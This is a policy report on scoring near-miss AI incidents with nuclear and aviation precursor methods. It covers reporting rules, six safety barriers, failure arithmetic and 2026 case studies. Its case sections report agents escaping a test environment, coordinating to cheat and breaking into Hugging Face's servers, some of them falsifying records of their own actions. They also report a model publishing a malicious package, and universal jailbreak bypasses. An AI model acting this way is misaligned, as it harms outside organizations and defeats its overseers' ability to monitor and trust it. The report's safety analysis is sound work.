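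The filter failure probably falls outside all of these rules, although precursor analysis handles this kind of event best. The near-miss clause excludes it because one of the developer's own safeguards prevented the harm. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse would be excluded for the same reason, since the plant's own operator closed the block valve in time. A regulator that hears only about cases where luck prevented the harm cannot learn how often the first filter fails or how much depends on the second.

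### Voluntary sharing or compulsory reports

The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry group, considers voluntary channels generally better suited than formal reporting to near-misses and other precursor events (*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, May 2026). It argues that broad definitions would produce so many reports that officials would overlook the serious ones, and that vague definitions would lead companies to report different things. It also expects companies to share less with one another if sharing could trigger a legal duty to report.

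The Forum already runs such a channel. In March 2025 its member companies agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, including ways to bypass safeguards. The pilot includes Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum says the pilot has led to concrete improvements in safety and security, but gives no figures. It is still exploring sharing with governments, so regulators currently receive no information from the channel that they could score.

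Wei and Heim offer some support for the Forum's view. They examined incident reporting in nine American settings: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Mandatory reporting mostly covers severe harm, while near-miss systems tend to be voluntary. They also agree that setting the reporting threshold too low can overwhelm a system with useless reports.

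Near-misses make up most of the available evidence. In one hospital study, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. Voluntary reporting systems can fail to attract companies. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a program modeled on aviation's, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads took part, and some later left because they thought it ineffective.

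Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be easier to recruit, since the developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share data about their models. But six have joined the Forum's pilot, and there are few frontier developers in total. Getting them to share information with a regulator may be harder.

Data breaches are perhaps the closest precedent for compulsory reports of failed safeguards, because a company may have to report a breach before anyone misuses the data. Wei and Heim cite research finding that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1 percent. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1 percent fewer complaints about breaches. California's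 law requires companies to report a theft of model weights only if it causes injury, so dangerous thefts that have not yet hurt anyone could similarly go unreported.

Voluntary reports would be a poor basis for license reviews, because a developer could improve its record by disclosing less. A regulator could address much of the Forum's objection by requiring reports only for a short list of specific failures, such as unauthorized access to model weights or a filter that stopped working for more than a set time. Companies could share everything else voluntarily.

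### How aviation protects people who report

In aviation, the best-known voluntary system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has received more than two million reports since 1975. Pilots, controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which has no power to regulate airlines and removes details that could identify the reporter. With certain exceptions, the FAA cannot use the reports in enforcement. Someone who unintentionally broke a rule can also avoid an FAA penalty by reporting it within 10 days, if the event involved no crime or accident and the person has had no violation in the previous five years.

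These protections keep learning separate from punishment. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems manage to serve both purposes, because people who fear a fine stop reporting. They suggest a separate system for each purpose. The FAA also brought pilots, airlines and others into the design of ASRS early on, which helped win their support.

An AI version of ASRS would face difficulties that aviation did not. ASRS protects individuals, whereas the AI laws require companies to report. California protects certain employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law, but a minor safeguard failure may be neither. Removing names would also do less to hide the source, since a description of the model and its safeguards could easily identify one of a handful of developers. If a report did hide the developer, the regulator could not use it to review that developer's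 license.

The AI Incident Reporting Act instead protects the company. Governments could not use a report "to regulate, or to bring an enforcement action against" the developer that filed it. They could still use it to respond to a danger, or pursue the developer with evidence obtained elsewhere. This protection might encourage candid reports, but it would probably also prevent a regulator from using a score based on a report to open a license review.

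### Why counts mislead

Even complete reports would not show which developer has the weakest safeguards, because the number of events also depends on how many people use the model, how often they attack it and how many bypasses the developer notices. In this invented comparison, the developer that looks worse changes with each measure:

| Measure | Developer A | Developer B | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
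| Reported bypasses in a year | 60 | 20 | A |
| Conversations in a year | 6 billion | 500 million | |
| Reported bypasses per 100 million conversations | 1 | 4 | B |
| Share of bypasses the developer notices | 10% | 80% | |
| Estimated true bypasses per 100 million conversations | 10 | 5 | A |
| Attempts per 100 million conversations | 1,000 | 100 | |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | B |

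Developer A has more bypasses per conversation because people attack its model more often, but Developer B has the weaker safeguard, since a larger share of attempts succeed. An event tree needs both the number of attempts and the share that succeed, which is the barrier's failure rate. NRC analysts have equivalent figures for reactors, but none of the American AI laws or bills described here specifically requires AI incident reports to include such figures.

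The share of bypasses that a developer notices is especially hard to estimate. If Developer A improved its monitoring enough to notice half of its bypasses, its reports would rise from 60 to 300 with no change in safety. A regulator that judged developers by their report counts would penalize Developer A for monitoring better.

Public databases have a similar problem. Volunteers submit the incidents in the AI Incident Database, and most of its top contributors come from civil society, so it is unlikely to contain near-misses that only a developer could see. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) tests the database against driverless-car reports that companies must file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The paper adapts a method for tracking epidemics, which divides the history of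 a type of incident into six phases, and compares the phases inferred from the database with those in the compulsory reports.

The two agreed hardly more often than chance. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The kappa was 0.062, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce 40 percent agreement, for instance, this kappa corresponds to about 44 percent.

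Experts who read the same database did find turning points that the automated statistical analysis had missed. The study concerns trends in one industry and did not test scores for single events, but it is still a good reason not to rely on a public database to show whether AI is becoming safer. The same researchers also studied deepfakes and found a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, but they had no compulsory reports to check it against. Researchers who want to track bypasses of frontier models also largely lack such reports.

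### What a report would need to contain

California requires a report of a critical safety incident to give the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A scorer using either the nuclear or the European aviation method would need much more information.

| Fact | Use in scoring | Required in California? |
|---|---|---|
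| The worst likely accident and how many people it could have hurt | Sets the end state and severity | Partly, in the reasons |
| What started the event | Identifies the initiating event | Not specifically |
| Which safeguards failed, worked or were never needed | Shows which barriers remained | No |
| What finally stopped the event | Separates a working barrier from luck | No |
| When each fault began and ended | Gives the exposure period | Only the incident date |
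| Any other safeguards out of service at the time | Reveals overlapping failures | No |
| Causes that several safeguards share | Prevents the scorer from treating them as independent | No |
| How heavily people used the model and how many known attempts they made | Provides the denominators | No |
| How the developer discovered the event | Helps estimate how many others it missed | No |

The AI Incident Reporting Act would add some of these facts, including the method of attack, any safeguard that failed and other information about causes. The Secretary of Commerce could require the rest without another law.

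A developer could not collect all of this in 72 hours. The Forum warns that deadlines which assume a finished investigation lead to unreliable reports. For severe incidents, Wei and Heim suggest an early notice followed by fuller reports. California allows developers to amend their reports but doesn't require it, whereas the AI Incident Reporting Act would require follow-up reports. The form should also let developers mark a fact as unknown, because otherwise a scorer may not be able to tell a guess from an established fact.

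## Defining the accident and the barriers for frontier AI

Even with a complete incident report, a scorer needs to know which accident to measure the incident against. The NRC uses core damage for reactors, but frontier AI has no agreed equivalent. Core damage is a state of the reactor that comes before any harm to the public. At Three Mile Island, for example, the core was severely damaged, but the containment building held in most of the radioactive material. Engineers can establish whether a core is damaged, and most routes to a large release pass through that state.

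*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) explains why accidents are harder to define for AI than for most regulated products. Drug regulators may not know how often a new drug will harm the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like and roughly what it costs. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong with frontier AI, and a probability means little until the analyst can describe the event it belongs to. A regulator could pick a few accidents and score events against those alone, but the scores would leave out every other accident, just as the NRC's precursor scores leave out security lapses that don't threaten the core.

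### Three possible end states

*Mass-casualty misuse* means that someone uses a model to kill many people, for example with a biological weapon. A regulator would have to choose a threshold for the number of deaths. California's law sets its threshold at 50 people killed or seriously injured. In *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, a proposal from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, Ortega (2025) considers worst cases with at least thousands of deaths within months. The meaning of this end state is clear because it is the harm itself, but much of the sequence leading to it happens in a laboratory or a target's computer network, where the developer can't see it.

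*Loss of control* means that a model acts against its developer's intentions and people cannot stop it. It is hard to say where this begins. For example, a model might copy itself to an outside server and run there for an hour before someone deletes it. A scorer would need a testable threshold, perhaps that the developer cannot shut down every running copy within 24 hours. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, as is a temperature limit for reactor fuel.

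*Theft of a dangerous model's weights* is the closest of the three to core damage, because an outsider either has a complete copy or doesn't, and harm may or may not follow. The theft of a weak model is only a commercial loss, so the regulator would have to say which models count as dangerous and revise the list as free alternatives catch up. Unlike a ruined core, which stays where it is, stolen weights can be copied any number of times, and nobody can recall them.

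### Why one scale may not serve all three

Suppose one event had a 1 in 100 chance of ending in the theft of a model's weights, and another had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in mass-casualty misuse. To compare them, an analyst needs the chance that stolen weights lead to mass casualties. If that chance is 1 in 10, the two events are equally likely to end in mass casualties, but if it is 1 in 1,000, the misuse event is 100 times as likely to. All these numbers are invented, and nobody has good evidence for the chance that stolen weights lead to mass casualties.

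Theft of a model's weights can also start a misuse sequence. The thief can retrain the model to stop refusing and run it without the developer's filters or monitoring, which removes several barriers at once. A regulator that added theft scores to misuse scores would therefore count some future accidents twice, the same error that inflated the early estimates of reactor core damage.

European aviation puts ten types of accident on one scale, which is possible because it measures nearly all of them by how many people could die. Loss of control has no obvious death toll. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that it also lacks relevant historical data. They warn that a numerical score can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is, particularly when people use it to compare different kinds of risk, and note that established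 standards don't require a single value. A regulator could therefore give each event up to three scores, each labeled with its end state, and never add them together.

### Six barriers

A scorer could group the defenses around a model into six barriers. No regulator uses this list, and any score built on it is only an illustration.

| Barrier | Misuse | Loss of control | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
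| 1. The model's trained restraint | The model refuses dangerous requests | The model does not evade its operators | Little help, unless the thief needs the model's cooperation |
| 2. Filters or isolation around it | Filters block dangerous requests and answers | A sealed environment keeps the model off the internet | The weights sit on an isolated network |
| 3. Monitoring and human response | Staff spot a pattern and suspend the account | Staff notice the behavior and shut the model down | Staff notice a large transfer and cut it off |
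| 4. Limits on access | Identity checks restrict who can use the model | The model has few passwords and permissions | Few employees can read the files |
| 5. Skill, materials and steps still needed | The user still has to build and deliver a weapon | The model still needs money and computers | The thief still has to get a very large file out intact |
| 6. Outside defenses | Suppliers refuse suspicious orders | Other organizations' security keeps the model out | Police catch the thief before the copy spreads |

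The list covers most of the frontier model safeguards identified in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), such as input filters, identity checks and incident response plans. The paper also includes red-teaming, in which testers attack a model. Red-teaming can show how often a barrier fails, but it doesn't stop anything during a real event, so it isn't a barrier here.

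The developer controls the first four barriers and has little influence over the outside defenses. For the fifth, the developer doesn't control what a user knows, but each improvement in the model may leave the user with less to do. The remaining steps are also very different for a chemistry student and an experienced weapons engineer using the same model. A failure rate for this barrier therefore has to specify both the model and the kind of user.

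In a real product, the same software may block a dangerous answer and alert the staff, so it belongs to both the second barrier and the third. If that software breaks, both barriers fail, and a scorer who counts the monitoring as intact will get a score that is much too low.

### What AI risk models can supply

Someone scoring frontier AI near-misses would look to AI risk models for the event trees and failure rates that the NRC gets from its plant models, but Ziosi and colleagues call risk modeling for frontier AI "nascent."

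The most direct attempt to bring over the nuclear method is by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Assessors write out a chain of steps from something the model can do to a harm in the world. They then estimate each step's probability, given the steps before it. In its simplest form:

chance of harm = (chance the capability exists) × (chance someone misuses it, if it exists) × (chance of harm, if someone misuses it)

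Test results can help an assessor estimate how likely a step is. If red-teamers got past a filter in 30 percent of attempts, for example, the assessor could use that figure as partial evidence of how likely a user is to get around the safeguards. The assessor would still have to judge how closely the test resembled real attacks.

The framework provides scales for the answers, with six levels of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and nine bands of likelihood, from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to odds longer than one to a trillion. Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands because exact probabilities for unprecedented events would be false precision. On average, though, a band covers a factor of more than 30. The NRC's threshold for a significant precursor is 1,000 times its threshold for an ordinary one, so about two such bands would cover the whole range between them.

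The framework also assesses a whole AI system rather than a single event, and it provides no standard failure rates for safeguards. When assessors still disagree after discussion, it uses the highest well-argued estimate, which is sensible for a safety assessment but would raise precursor scores. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that the results may not be perfectly reproducible.

The research organization SaferAI has gone furthest with actual numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk from four factors:

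expected yearly damage = (number of attackers) × (attempts per attacker per year) × (chance that an attempt succeeds) × (damage per success)

Modest help from AI at every stage of an attack can greatly increase risk because the factors multiply. In an example with invented numbers, 200 attackers each try five times a year, succeed once in 1,000 attempts and do $50 million of damage per success, which averages $50 million of damage a year. If AI doubled each of these four factors, the average would rise sixteenfold to $800 million a year.

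The method is also meant to cover biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but so far SaferAI has tested it extensively only on cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built models of nine kinds of attack and linked the four factors to scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time increased the risk. No single factor explained most of the increase.

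Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one of the nine scenarios, and the researchers had language models play experts to produce estimates on a larger scale. The language models predicted less total risk than the people did, and the gap grew as the benchmark task got harder. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

The human experts varied much more in their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, than in their estimates of probabilities. This is mildly encouraging for precursor scoring, which starts from an event that has already happened and mostly requires probabilities. But a probability can't exceed 1, so those estimates had less room to differ.

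Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. They propose a process called "dark speculation" to address the third group. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and cost. The teams repeat this with new stories, and each round moves another catastrophe from the third group to the second.

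This approach is based on a US Treasury exercise on terrorism insurance. The Treasury gave insurers the street corner, wind speed and amount of radioactive cesium for a fictional car bomb in Atlanta, and asked them to estimate their losses. In one of the paper's AI scenarios, a terrorist gets a nerve agent recipe from an AI model, makes five vials in a borrowed laboratory and contaminates 20 New York subway cars.

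The paper includes a formula for what an analyst misses by considering only past events:

expected loss missed = (1 − *π*) × (yearly frequency) × (average loss)

Here *π* is the chance that the analyst would have noticed the imagined risk anyway. If a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $100 billion, its expected cost is $100 million a year. An analyst with a 20 percent chance of noticing it would underestimate the risk by $80 million a year on average. These inputs are also invented, because the paper offers a procedure but no estimates for AI. Its stories could still help a scorer, since each one is a possible path through an event tree. Separating the writers from the underwriters should also keep a story from getting a high probability just because it is vivid. But as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can check an estimated loss against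 a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

None of this work provides measured failure rates for each barrier, which an NRC analyst takes for granted. A developer could measure some of these rates itself by, for example, attacking its own filter thousands of times a day, far more often than any nuclear plant tests a generator.

### Barriers that fail together

A scorer can't multiply the failure rates of AI barriers that might fail from the same cause, as a reactor's two generators might. Suppose a dangerous request has to get past three barriers that each fail 1 time in 10.

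| How the barriers fail | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 |
| One failure in ten has a cause that disables all three | About 0.011 |
| Always together | 0.1 |

The highest figure is 100 times the lowest, even though each barrier's individual reliability is the same in every row. Even a small shared cause contributes much of the total. In the middle row, it occurs in 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, of cases, while separate failures, at 0.09 per barrier, add only about 0.0007.

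Many things could cause several AI barriers to fail together. The model, the filter and the automated monitor may all be language models trained on similar text, so a request in an obscure code might confuse all three. One wrong setting could switch off both the filter and the log that staff would use to notice the problem. Murray and colleagues note that simple methods of assigning probabilities to AI safety arguments often rely on doubtful assumptions of independence. Ziosi and colleagues list the links between risks as an unsolved problem on which researchers have no consensus.

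Nuclear analysts faced the same objection and changed their models. The NRC's plant models treat the failure of several similar parts from one cause as a separate event with its own probability. Analysts estimate that probability from records of equipment that failed together.

A developer could start building such records by running the same attacks against each barrier separately. Suppose that out of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the model and 100 get past the filter when it is tested alone. If the barriers failed independently, about 10 attacks would get past both. If 60 do, the filter misses 60 percent of the attacks that get past the model, and the scorer should use 0.6 for that branch instead of 0.1. The test wouldn't reveal every shared cause of failure, since a mistaken setting in the live product might not exist in the test version.

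### Attackers who try again and tell others

Nobody searches for the conditions that will make a backup pump fail, but attackers do search for the words that will get past a safeguard. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a safeguard fails 1 time in 1,000, the chance that somebody has beaten it is 63 percent after 1,000 attempts and over 99 percent after 5,000. SaferAI's method allows for this by counting attackers and attempts separately.

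Sharing a bypass raises the risk, because a bypass that works for one person may then work for everybody. Suppose someone posts a working bypass online, 500 people a day use it, and the developer takes seven days to block it. Each use has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting past all the remaining barriers. A scorer who looks at a single use gets 0.00001. The formula gives a probability of about 0.034, or roughly 1 in 29, that at least one of the 3,500 uses gets past them all.

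The longer calculation works like the NRC's exposure period, but counts uses of the bypass instead of days without a generator. It assumes that the 3,500 uses are independent, and they may not be. If the later barriers hold because the model's instructions contain an error, the same error protects against all 3,500 people, and the chance of disaster may be hardly higher than with one person. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.00001 to 0.034, depending on why the remaining barriers hold. A scorer would have to find out the reason, which can't be learned from a count of bypasses.

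### Many copies and frequent updates

The valve that stuck at Davis-Besse was of a type installed at several plants. A flaw in an AI model is present in every copy of the model. If a model handles 50 million conversations a day, a fault that appears once in 10 million conversations will appear about five times a day. Copies can also undermine a barrier directly, because a model used to monitor another copy of itself may have the same blind spot.

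The reactor method can accommodate this if the scorer treats the model version, rather than the single conversation, as what failed. Having many copies also helps because faults show up sooner, and the developer can often correct all the copies it runs with a simultaneous update, whereas plant owners have to repair valves one by one. The developer can't correct copies that someone has stolen or that it has released for anyone to download.

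Dependence between different developers' systems is harder to model. Wisakanto and colleagues consider methods for analyzing failures correlated across AI systems a crucial gap in current research.

Frequent updates weaken the statistics. An NRC analyst can pool years of tests on similar generators, but a new model may respond differently to the same attack. The danger itself can also change quickly. In an early example from Ortega, OpenAI rated GPT-4o a low risk for chemical and biological weapons in 2024 and rated o1, released that December, a medium risk. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the problem to modeling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

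This matters more when the developer can't retest a barrier quickly. If a filter stops all of 3,000 varied attacks, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it fails no more than about 1 time in 1,000 against attacks of that kind, and a computer can repeat the test for each new version. But if staff practice emergency response once a month, and a new model changes what they have to recognize every four months, they can complete only four drills before each change. Four successful drills are consistent, at the same level of confidence, with a team that fails about half the time. The score for an event that only human response could have stopped will therefore be very uncertain.

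SaferAI tries to keep its risk estimates current by tying them to benchmark scores, so that a new model's results update them without another round of expert interviews. This works only until models can solve every task in the benchmark. A regulator could also require a new assessment after each major update or newly discovered bypass, two triggers that Wisakanto and colleagues suggest. Each score would then need a date and a model version, and would expire when the next trigger occurred.

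### Methods that expect the model to be incomplete

All these repairs assume that the analyst has drawn roughly the right event tree. NASA developed its Accident Precursor Analysis largely because that assumption had failed. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on several flights before the loss of Challenger in 1986, and foam had struck the shuttle before the loss of Columbia in 2003. Engineers using NASA's method treat such an anomaly as a sign that the risk model may be incomplete. They ask what caused it, where else the same cause could act, and whether it could do more harm under worse conditions. If the risk model doesn't include the resulting accident, they add it.

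At Davis-Besse, this approach would have drawn attention to the operators' decision to turn off the emergency pumps, which the risk models of the time handled poorly. For an AI event, it would put more weight on surprise than on the calculated score. We would learn little from a familiar trick that beats a filter about as often as expected. If a model gets out of a sealed environment by a route nobody had considered, the event tree lacked a branch, and any score calculated from that tree was wrong. For a regulator, this approach has a weakness because surprise depends on what the developer had thought of. A developer with a careless risk model would be surprised more often, or might not recognize an anomaly at all.

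Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation, rail and other industries, does without failure probabilities. As Mylius explains, it defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Analysts work in four stages:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw who or what controls each part of the system, including people and software.
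3. Ask how each control action could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause those unsafe actions.

At the third stage, the analyst considers four ways that an action can go wrong. When an account looks suspicious, for example, staff might never suspend it, suspend the wrong account, act after the user already has the answers, or lift the suspension too soon. All four can happen without a broken part, and an event tree with a single branch for "monitoring works" could miss them all.

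STPA can take fairly little staff time. In a Google pilot that Mylius describes, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service, and fixing these in advance would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But STPA can't show which of two events came closer to a disaster, and a regulator can't use it to set a numerical threshold. It would be more useful for checking the list of barriers before anyone assigns a probability.

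### Scoring against the developer's own claims

Ortega's proposal doesn't require choosing a probability. Before releasing a frontier model to the public, a developer would write a *national security case*, a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. The argument would consist of specific claims, each supported by evidence such as test results. An incident would be "any event which weakens a claim made in a national security case," and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

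In Ortega's example, a developer has claimed that its model can't meaningfully help a technically skilled person who is not a cybersecurity expert carry out a certain attack on critical infrastructure. The developer then discovers that the model is coaching someone through that attack on an electrical substation. The claim is false, so the developer must report the event even if no power is lost. Ortega compares this with the NRC's rules, under which a Connecticut plant reported in 2024 that its secondary containment had been out of action for eight hours, though nothing suggested an imminent core meltdown.

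Ortega argues that this test is clearer than the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" certain harms. A developer's staff may not know what is plausible at a water treatment plant, but they can look up what their own company claimed. The test would also catch an event like the week-long filter failure, which current laws miss, if the safety argument relied on that filter.

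That condition is also the proposal's main weakness because, as Ortega admits, a developer that claims less has less to report. One suggested remedy is for the agency to review each safety case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Broad claims are harder to avoid, but it is also harder to tell when an event has weakened one, and the proposal does not specify how much evidence is needed to decide this. Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025), a short summary of the proposal, describes an incident as something that "invalidates" the safety case by weakening a claim, which sounds like a stricter test.

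Numerical claims would make the standard easier to set. Suppose a developer claims that its filter misses at most 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests, and an audit of 500 such requests finds three misses. If the claim were true, only about 1.4 percent of such audits would find three or more misses. A regulator could decide in advance that a result weakens the claim if it would have less than a 5 percent chance of occurring were the claim true.

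The proposal covers only models that the public can use, although Ortega notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use. It also doesn't rank incidents. A small error in a test result and the coaching of a saboteur could both weaken a claim, and the agency would still need to measure how close each came to an accident to decide which to investigate first. The two approaches could work together. The developer's claims would determine which events it has to report and give the scorer initial failure rates to put into the event tree and test.

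## Scoring recent AI events by both methods

Three events from 2026 can show how the two scoring methods work on frontier AI, though all the scores below are illustrative. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, testers found ways around its safeguards, and OpenAI fixed the ones they reported. In July, two OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In a separate test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on the open internet.

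The second and third events did some harm, because the models got into real computers belonging to outsiders. Both events still fell far short of a lasting loss of control, so an analyst can treat them as precursors to something worse. A closeness score doesn't measure the harm they did, so a regulator would have to record it separately.

### A bypass that testers found before release

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds before launch. In every round it found universal bypasses, which get around the model's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model). Some took the testers only hours to develop. The bypasses kept working during long cyberattack tasks and didn't seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI reproduced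 and fixed the ones UK AISI reported, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

Other recent models had the same problem. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that in April UK AISI found a universal bypass for GPT-5.5 within six hours. For Anthropic's Fable 5, AISI needed hours to find a bypass for single exchanges and days to extend it to longer tasks.

A suitable end state for the GPT-5.6 bypass is mass-casualty misuse, perhaps a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals. The testers got the help they asked for, so the model's trained restraint and the filters around it both failed. The model wasn't public yet, so limits on access stopped the event. An assessor would have to mark monitoring as unknown, because a successful test doesn't show whether OpenAI's staff would notice a criminal using the same bypass. The remaining steps are also unknown, since they depend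 on the attacker. Outside defenses, such as the hospitals' own security, were still in place.

### The OpenAI models that entered Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model had left the test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and turned off the filters it uses in its products.

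Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. The agents, copies of the models working on their own with software tools, were looking for ways to cheat on the test. They found a way to leave one another messages, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

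According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, and the company verified that its software packages were clean.

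Some agents recognized the break-in as wrong and refused to take part, but a few refusals can't stop a large group if the rest carry on. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack picked up, more than 90 percent quickly joined.

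The isolation around the models failed too. The limits on access also failed, since agents obtained administrator rights inside OpenAI's research systems.

Monitoring is harder to judge. OpenAI already had monitors that read the reasoning of many of its models, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. A different security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run didn't need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI made some repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's staff connected their models to the break-in only on 20 July, after another alert on 19 July.

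By then Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, dates the last action in its systems to 13 July, after its security team cut network access. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face's controls had also denied 84 operations, but the agents still reached one store of 136 keys. Wijk and colleagues offer another explanation for why the attack faded. By the morning of 12 July, many agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators, and the break-in hadn't produced much that helped them cheat. It is therefore unclear how much credit Hugging Face's defenses deserve.

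The end state for this event is loss of control, with the 24-hour shutdown test from the previous section as its threshold. OpenAI stopped the active test runs soon after it investigated the 19 July alert. It reported shutting down all work with that family of research models by 23 July, then found one more little-used version and shut it down on 29 July. Under a strict reading of the definition, the event might already have reached the end state, although OpenAI was slow to find the last version rather than unable to stop it. A usable definition would have to specify when the 24 hours begin and whether an overlooked version counts.

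Some of the evidence is also imperfect. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, looked mainly at the period from 7 to 13 July, and had to let the company remove non-public information from their report. In roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The falsifications they saw were small, but a scorer relies on the same records as the people monitoring the models.

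### Claude Mythos 5's malicious package

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth.

In the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left a connection open. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. PyPI's security systems then removed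 the package.

Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay." It then concluded that it was in a simulation and went ahead. In July, Anthropic saw this as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's training. It withdrew that interpretation in September, after its researchers reran the model from several points in the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real and found that it carried on unless the evidence was unambiguous. An assessor using the July account might have marked restraint as unknown because the model had been misinformed, but the September findings make it hard to mark restraint as anything but failed.

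The isolation also failed, and nobody was watching the test closely enough to notice, so Anthropic learned of the incident only from its later review. At least some limits on access remained, because the test ran on separate equipment with no access to the company's sensitive systems or customer data. The model also tried and failed to get money to pay for a phone number. It was a single copy working alone, and would have needed much more to keep running beyond Anthropic's control. The barrier that stopped this event was an outside defense, PyPI's removal of the package.

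Anthropic also tested whether its newer safeguards would have caught the three incidents it found first. The cyber filters on its released Fable 5 model would have blocked all three. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the claim that everything was simulated misled the monitor too. An analyst therefore couldn't treat the model's restraint and this monitor as independent safeguards.

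### Marking the six barriers

These six barriers have no agreed order, unlike those in the European scheme, so this illustration counts every barrier that stopped the event or remained in place. A failed barrier gets no points, and if it is unknown whether a barrier held, the score is a range. As in the European scheme, a low score means the event came close to its end state. The score has no severity letter because nobody knows how many people would die in a loss of control.

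The first set of weights gives each barrier 1 point. The second set gives 3 points each to filters or isolation and to limits on access, 2 each to restraint and monitoring, and 1 each to the last two. The second set loosely follows the European weights, which are higher for early barriers.

| Barrier | GPT-5.6 bypass | OpenAI at Hugging Face | Mythos 5 package |
|---|---|---|---|
| End state | Mass-casualty misuse | Loss of control | Loss of control |
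| 1. Trained restraint | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| 2. Filters or isolation | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| 3. Monitoring and human response | Unknown | Failed | Failed |
| 4. Limits on access | Stopped | Failed | Remaining |
| 5. Skill, materials and steps still needed | Unknown | Remaining | Remaining |
| 6. Outside defenses | Remaining | Stopped | Stopped |
| Illustrative score, equal weights | 2 to 4 | 2 | 3 |
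| Illustrative score, second weights | 4 to 7 | 2 | 5 |

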